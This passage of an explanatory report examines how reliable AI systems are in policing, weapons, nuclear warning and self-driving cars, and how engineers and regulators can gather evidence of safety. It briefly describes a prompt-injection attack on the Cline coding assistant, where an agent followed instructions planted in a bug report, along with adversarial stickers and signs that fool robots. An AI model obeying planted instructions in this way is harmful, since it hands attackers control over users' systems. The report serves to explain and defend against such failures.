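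Both explanations are partly true. The software works less well on blurred images taken from above than on clear, frontal photographs, and it returns a match without a reason that a detective could check. In tests that NIST published in 2019, many algorithms also falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though the differences were much smaller for some of the most accurate. But an ordinary check of Woodruff's condition against the witness's description would have raised doubts whatever the software had returned.

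By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. The true number may be higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. The error rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many searches led to correct arrests. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a match or on a lineup that follows directly from one. They need separate evidence that links the person to the crime.

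### Military systems in the field

Reports of failures by autonomous weapons often attribute to "AI" faults that are unrelated to neural networks. The deadliest well-documented cases predate the current technology. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that Patriot's rules for recognising missiles were so broad that the descending aircraft fitted them, and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

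Patriot's rules were brittle, but people had written them, so investigators could read them and identify which criterion was too broad, which they could not do with a neural network's weights.

Recent trouble with US Navy drone boats also seems to involve ordinary faults. In August 2025 Reuters reported that one boat stalled during a test off California and another hit it and ran over its deck. In an earlier test, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. Reuters' sources blamed software glitches and human error. Any neural network involved may have worked perfectly in both cases, and a more robust one would not have prevented either accident.

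The clearest reports of network errors come from target recognition. Bloomberg reported in 2024 on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to find objects in drone and satellite images. Soldiers in one US Army corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental network that had learned to find a missile from one angle. On images from another angle it was right about 25% of the time, but its own estimate of its success rate was 90%, which gave no warning of the failure. These were exercises and experiments, so no one was hurt.

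The most serious allegation of harm involves a system that recommended targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 cited six intelligence officers who said that the army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the officers, a check of a sample found that about 10% of its choices were wrong, and some officers spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that the system only helped analysts cross-reference information. If the officers are right, humans approved every strike but had little chance of catching the system's errors.

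Autonomy can also make weapons work better. Radio jamming cuts many Ukrainian drones off from their pilots just before they reach a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that software which guides the drone over the last stretch raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures come from interviews, not a controlled test. The pilot still chooses the target, and the network only has to keep following it, which is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar vehicle is hostile.

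### Where deliberate deception has done harm

None of the cases above involved someone altering an input to fool a neural network. Most such attacks are known only from tests. Researchers have put stickers on road signs, shone lasers at robots' cameras and printed signs that hijack a robot's plans, but no public investigation has traced a road crash or injury to one of these methods.

The best-known military example is also a test. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, describes how a Pentagon research agency spent several days training a robot to detect approaching Marines, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Some somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, with no technical knowledge of the system beyond the fact that it had learned from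 people walking normally.

Attacks on sensors and signals have done damage that did not depend on a neural network making a mistake. Russian jamming, which drowns out satellite navigation signals, made US-supplied Excalibur artillery shells far less accurate in Ukraine. Daniel Patt, a defence researcher, told the US Congress in 2024 that the share of shells hitting their targets had fallen from 70% to 6% within weeks. Jamming and spoofing have also affected ships. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea, which the maritime analysts Windward attributed to interference with the ship's satellite positioning.

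Criminals have profited from fooling face-recognition checks. In 2021, Chinese prosecutors described how two people bought photographs of strangers, animated them so the faces appeared to blink and nod, and used a doctored phone to feed them to a tax authority's identity check. They used the resulting accounts to issue false invoices worth about $76 million.

Prompt injection has also been used in real attacks. In February 2026 someone broke into the release system of Cline, a coding assistant, and published a version that secretly installed another AI agent. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who had found the weakness, said the attacker got in by putting instructions in a bug report, which an AI agent read and followed. The agent that was installed was not itself malicious, but the attacker could just as easily have installed malicious software.

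Attackers seem to prefer methods that take little effort and make money. A few lines of text can reach thousands of computers, whereas putting a sticker on a road sign earns the attacker nothing. A wartime enemy may still find it worthwhile to spend months designing a pattern that hides its vehicles, so the lack of such attacks on civilian roads is little reassurance that weapons would be safe from them.

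### The dispute over fully autonomous weapons

In February 2026 these doubts about reliability led to an open dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was using the company's Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power such weapons. He also wrote that these weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

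The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely about who sets the limits. The Pentagon held that the law and its own rules, not the company that sells a tool, should decide how the armed forces use it. When Anthropic did not give way, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

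The Pentagon's rules don't ban fully autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that senior officials approve most new autonomous weapons after a review, and that developers test them under realistic conditions. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

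Amodei gave no error rates, but he spoke against his company's interest when he said its product was unfit for a use its customer wanted to keep open. The evidence on language models supports him. Prompt injection has succeeded against every model in the largest public test, and most current models attempted dangerous tasks when a robot's video was blurred. Similar conditions are common on battlefields, where smoke and dust obscure cameras and opponents try to deceive.

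His claim is about general-purpose models such as Claude, and doesn't settle the question for narrow systems. A network that recognises incoming missiles over open sea has fewer kinds of object to tell apart, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly. Supporters of autonomous weapons also point out that soldiers make terrible mistakes when they are tired, frightened or angry. It is fair to ask for that comparison, but nobody has published the combat data needed to make it. A network's errors may also be less independent than those of soldiers. Other soldiers may not repeat one soldier's mistake, but a thousand drones with the same weights may all make the same one within minutes.

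### Nuclear warning and the missing training data

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported a nuclear attack just after midnight on 26 September 1983. The system first showed one missile launched from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later found that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

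The software followed rules that people had written, with no neural network involved, and it failed when the sun, clouds and satellites lined up in a way its designers had not foreseen. Petrov could not check its reasoning, but he knew things it didn't take into account. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar showed nothing, and he knew the satellite system was new and had been rushed into service.

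The incident does not prove that a human will catch a machine's error, though it is often told as if it did. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. He also believed that colleagues with more conventional military training might have passed the warning on.

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre says that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. He objects to relying on neural networks here because they need examples to learn from, and there are none of a nuclear attack between great powers. Developers can simulate one, but the simulation will contain only what they expect. Sensors produce plenty of data in peacetime, but in a crisis forces disperse, commanders change their routines and each side tries to mislead the other. A crisis therefore causes a distribution shift just when an error would do the most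 harm.

The lack of data on real nuclear wars does not necessarily count equally against humans and machines. Officers haven't experienced nuclear war either, and they also train on simulations, but Petrov did not need past examples of nuclear attacks to ask why anyone would start a war with five missiles. He reasoned from what an attacker would want to achieve. Language models can produce that sort of reasoning too, but no record of real cases shows how often they would get it right, and their stated confidence is a poor substitute for one.

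Real attacks are so rare that even an extremely accurate detector will produce almost all false alarms. The US military therefore looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different principles, such as heat-detecting satellites and ground-based radar. The same cloud is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. If a single neural network combined their data into one verdict, an error in that network could undo the protection that separate sensors provide.

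There is a reasonable case for using AI in supporting roles, such as predicting when a radar component will fail, translating intercepted messages or picking out the satellite photographs an analyst should see first. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US nuclear forces, argued in 2024 that AI could give leaders more time by processing information faster, but must never make the decision for them. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

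These supporting tasks have lower stakes than attack warning and, more importantly, people can check the results. Radar parts fail regularly, so engineers can count how often the failure predictions are right. An analyst can look at the photograph the software picked out. Nobody can measure a network's accuracy at recognising a nuclear first strike, and a president with a few minutes to respond may have no time to check a software-written summary, even if the software's official role is only to advise.

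## What evidence would show that a system is reliable enough?

Nobody can measure how well a network recognises a nuclear first strike, because none has ever happened. Road deaths are common enough to count, but they are so rare per mile that even a very long driving record without a death is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each task with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it completes $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

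$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a system completes n test tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. If an agent completed all 26 airline tasks in the Princeton study, we could conclude only that it fails less than about 11% of such tasks. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure. The Princeton researchers want companies to set minimum reliability thresholds before they deploy agents, and a strict threshold would require tests of roughly that size.

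Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars for the research institute RAND. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

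Those miles would show only that the fleet is no worse than average. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, researchers would have to wait for about 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no worse than average.

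### What a clean record leaves out

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in which the system ran, so miles driven in Phoenix don't bound the death rate in snow. To get the same assurance for snow alone, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles in snow. If snow made up 2% of its driving, that would take almost 14 billion miles in total.

The record also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Retraining a network can change its behaviour in any situation, so strictly the count of miles starts again with each new version. A company that replaced its software after 50 million miles without a death would have shown only that the old version caused fewer than 6 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate. Engineers need separate evidence for their usual assumption that a new version is at least as safe as the last.

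The US regulator NHTSA found that Waymo's driverless taxis had driven past school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo finished installing a correction across its fleet on 17 November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA began investigating a year later whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the installation. The fleet was growing, which may explain why the later incidents outnumber the earlier ones, but a complete fix would have left none. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so a count of crashes would not have revealed this fault.

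Even a long record without failures doesn't show how well a system would withstand attacks, because the rule of three assumes that failures happen by chance. Evidence about attacks has to come from people who try to cause failures. The most useful result would be an estimate of the effort an attack takes, such as how many weeks of expert work and how much computing a team needed to make a car misread a sign.

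Developers start with some knowledge, however. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a mailing list on system safety, reworks Kalra and Paddock's problem and argues that the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose there are two possibilities: the car causes deaths at a tenth of the human rate, or at twice the human rate. The chance of 100 million miles without a death is 90% in the first case and 11% in the second. After that many miles without a death, engineers who were 90% sure of the safer possibility can be almost 99% sure, while those who were 50% sure can be only 89% sure.

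That earlier confidence has to come from sources such as simulations, tests on closed tracks or an analysis of the design. But only a deployed fleet can collect hundreds of millions of miles, so demanding near-certainty before any deployment would prevent developers from gathering that evidence. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

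### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the strongest published record of any driverless system. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo published.

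| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The any-injury crashes include 7 with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93, and 9 with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65. Waymo counts every crash that involved contact with one of its cars, whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked in a valid space.

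Waymo did this analysis itself, though it published the method in peer-reviewed journals and released the data for others to check. The human figures come from police records and exclude motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

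The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar result using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to the regulator between 2021 and 2024, and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes involving Waymo cars over about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

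Both analyses found fewer injury crashes, despite using very different benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27, probably mainly because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives busy streets more weight. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes there by Waymo's method and 76% fewer by IIHS's. The IIHS study is not entirely independent of Waymo, since only Waymo knows how far its cars have driven. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that outsiders can't calculate other companies' crash rates because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

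In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it was based on only two crashes, which is too few to interpret. Almost half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, which probably explains some of the drop in injuries. It can't explain the drop in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), critics object that the comparison sets new cars with expensive sensors against an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and so mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo's help, found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021,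 so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap. The objection about distracted drivers is harder to answer because nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than the human average does not by itself make a deployment safe.

According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The school bus cases support his point, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting a child creates a serious risk that crash figures don't include.

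The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver* counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by August 2026. In two, in San Francisco and Tempe, a human driver or rider ran into an empty Waymo from behind. Waymo reported to NHTSA that its car in Tempe was travelling at 8 mph, slowing to turn into a car park. In the third, in Dallas, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo that had slowed to about 5 mph, by the company's account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*. Nobody has found Waymo at fault in any of the three, but a fair comparison has to include them because the figures for human drivers also include those who were not to blame.

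Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, there would have been about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's count is two, because its analysis covers five areas that don't include Dallas. If Waymo's true rate equaled the human rate, chance would still produce two or fewer about 6% of the time. The cities and years in the two datasets also don't match exactly. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

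The large drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since the same crashes tend to cause both. But it can't rule out a rare fault that appears across the whole fleet at once, a problem human drivers don't have. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) is right if it means deaths, or cities with snow, which Waymo's figures do not cover. Its claim is hard to defend for injuries in the cities where Waymo operates, because two analyses agree so closely.

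### Operating limits

Engineers who can't collect more evidence can make a narrower claim. They state the conditions in which a system may run (the car industry calls these its operational design domain) and test it thoroughly in those conditions. During the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars stayed off motorways. Similarly, a hospital could let a network read X-rays only from the types of scanner it has been tested on.

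Limits help only if something enforces them. Enforcement is easiest when an ordinary program can check the condition without relying on the network, as with the car's speed or the scanner model recorded in an X-ray file. Fog and dirty lenses are harder to check for because they degrade the camera that would have to detect them, and Tesla's software often failed to detect them in time. An attacker may also be able to fake the condition. False GPS signals, for instance, could lead a car to keep driving outside its permitted area.

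A car that reaches a limit in moving traffic needs a safe way to stop, because it can't switch itself off there. Engineers need evidence that this way of stopping will work even when the main network doesn't.

### A simpler controller that can take over

The Simplex design provides a backup for a neural network that controls a machine. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. The neural network normally controls the machine, and the engineers assume that it will sometimes be wrong. A simple controller, which uses conventional methods that engineers can analyse, can bring the machine to a safe state. A monitor watches the machine and hands control to the simple controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable.

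The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a small robot vehicle travels at speed $v$, its brakes slow it at a rate $a$, and they take time $t$ to respond. It needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 2 metres per second, with $a = 2$ metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, that is 1.4 metres. If a laser scanner detects anything closer than that ahead, the monitor is already too late, so it has to switch a little earlier. It doesn't need to know what the object is, which avoids the trouble Uber's software had with Elaine Herzberg's changing labels.

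Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a rover with a camera and a laser scanner, and on an upside-down pendulum that a motor must keep balanced. For the pendulum, they calculated a set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller is guaranteed to restore balance, and the monitor switches to that controller before the pendulum leaves the set. They ran the network and the safety software in separate compartments of one computer, so that a crash, delay or hack in the network's compartment would not stop the safety software. They report that the backup prevented faults in both machines, though a small rover is far easier to protect than a car in traffic.

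This design lets engineers verify the monitor and the backup, which are simple enough to check, instead of the network. It works only if a simple program can recognise danger and a simple safe action exists. An obstacle ahead meets both conditions, but a misread stop sign may not, because the road can look empty until another car crosses it. No simple controller can diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray, so a network that reads X-rays needs a doctor as its backup. For an agent, ordinary code can do part of the monitor's job by blocking risky tool requests.

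Switching also creates problems. If the monitor hands control back too soon, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and make the machine unstable. If it switches too readily, the car will keep stopping for no reason. Uber delayed its car's braking for one second because it feared such unnecessary stops.

### Two detectors that miss the same thing

Engineers often add a second detector in case the first one fails. Suppose each of two detectors misses 1% of stop signs. If their misses are independent, both miss the same sign in

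$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or 0.01% of cases. If half of the first detector's misses are also misses for the second, the figure is

$$0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005,$$

or 0.5%. The second detector then only halves the number of missed signs, when a calculation that assumed independence would have promised a hundredfold reduction.

Misses can coincide this often without any connection between the detectors, because whatever makes a sign hard for one detector tends to make it hard for the other. Suppose that 2% of signs are partly covered in snow, and that each detector has a 50% chance of missing a snowy sign, independently of the other, but never misses a clear one. Each detector then misses 1% of all signs. For any snowy sign, there is a one in four chance that both miss it, so they both miss 0.5% of all signs.

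Ordinary software has the same problem. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers or teams write separate programs to the same specification and ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same test cases much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

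Similar training makes this worse for neural networks. If the training images contain no snow, every network trained on them will have the same gap. If a marker predicts the diagnosis in a hospital's X-rays, any network trained on those X-rays may learn to rely on it. Separately trained networks also tend to share fragile features, so a second detector may add very little protection against an attack.

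It helps to use detectors that work differently, such as a camera and a laser scanner, or a network and a digital map that lists every stop sign. Darkness affects a camera but not a laser scanner. But heavy snow can affect both, and a map goes out of date. The rule for combining the answers also matters. A car that stops whenever either detector reports a sign misses fewer real signs than with one detector, but it stops for the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect.

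Engineers who want to claim a joint miss rate of 0.01% have to test the two detectors together. By the rule of three, they need about 30,000 independent encounters with stop signs, with at least one detector finding the sign every time. Testing each detector separately and multiplying their miss rates would take far fewer encounters, but it assumes that the detectors fail independently, which needs to be proved.

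### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with an overall claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Waymo says its safety case explains the system, the methods and measures used to test it, and the results. Waymo checks each new version of its software against set criteria before release, and afterwards uses crash figures to check that process.

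For a sign reader, the overall claim might be that a missed stop sign will not cause a car to enter a junction dangerously. The developer would have to show that the network finds stop signs in every permitted condition, that the car detects when it has left those conditions, and that it can then stop safely. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and a good average can't make up for missing evidence on one of them.

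Some of that evidence can come from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation is useful because real fatal crashes are rare, but these reconstructions cover only crashes that human drivers had. The simulation can't include mistakes that only the software would make unless engineers have thought of them.

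Nobody can test a system in every situation, so a safety case needs a reason to believe that the system will behave in untested situations as it did in tested ones. Opacity makes it harder to give that reason. Engineers can read the rules in a conventional brake controller, work out where they change the output and test on both sides of each change, but they can't list those points for a neural network. They can't even be sure that a network that classifies chest X-rays bases its output on the lungs.

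Formal verification can support claims about narrow properties, such as stability under tiny pixel changes, but not claims about fog or chest tubes. Opacity also makes it harder to argue that an updated network is still safe, since engineers can't point to the part that changed and show that the rest is the same. Developers can reduce the problem by basing as much of the argument as possible on parts that people can check, such as operating limits, a simple monitor or a doctor's review, but they then need evidence that those parts work too. A safety case that relied on Uber's operator to watch the road would have failed this requirement.

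The developer usually writes the safety case and has a strong interest in concluding that the system is safe. An outside reviewer should therefore look for what it leaves out, especially hazards.

### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these demands legally binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate their systems are and how they measured this. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers can achieve through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against tampering with training data, adversarial examples and attempts to extract confidential information.

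Article 15 sets no error rate. "Appropriate" may mean something different for a system that sorts job applications than for one that reads scans. The technical standards meant to fill in the details have been slow to arrive. The Act also leaves road vehicles largely to separate legislation and excludes military systems, so the article doesn't directly cover either.

The Act's duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

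In NIST's report on adversarial machine learning, which is voluntary guidance in the United States, Vassilev and colleagues warn that the available defences have serious limits. Many have not been proven to work, testers lack reliable ways to compare them, and making a model more robust can make it less accurate. Organisations that use AI therefore have to decide how much of the remaining risk they can accept.

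A regulator who takes that warning seriously can't ask a company to prove that nobody will ever fool its system. Article 15 instead requires security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. A company could make a credible case by stating which attacks outside testers tried, how long they spent, how often they succeeded and how much harm a successful attack could do.
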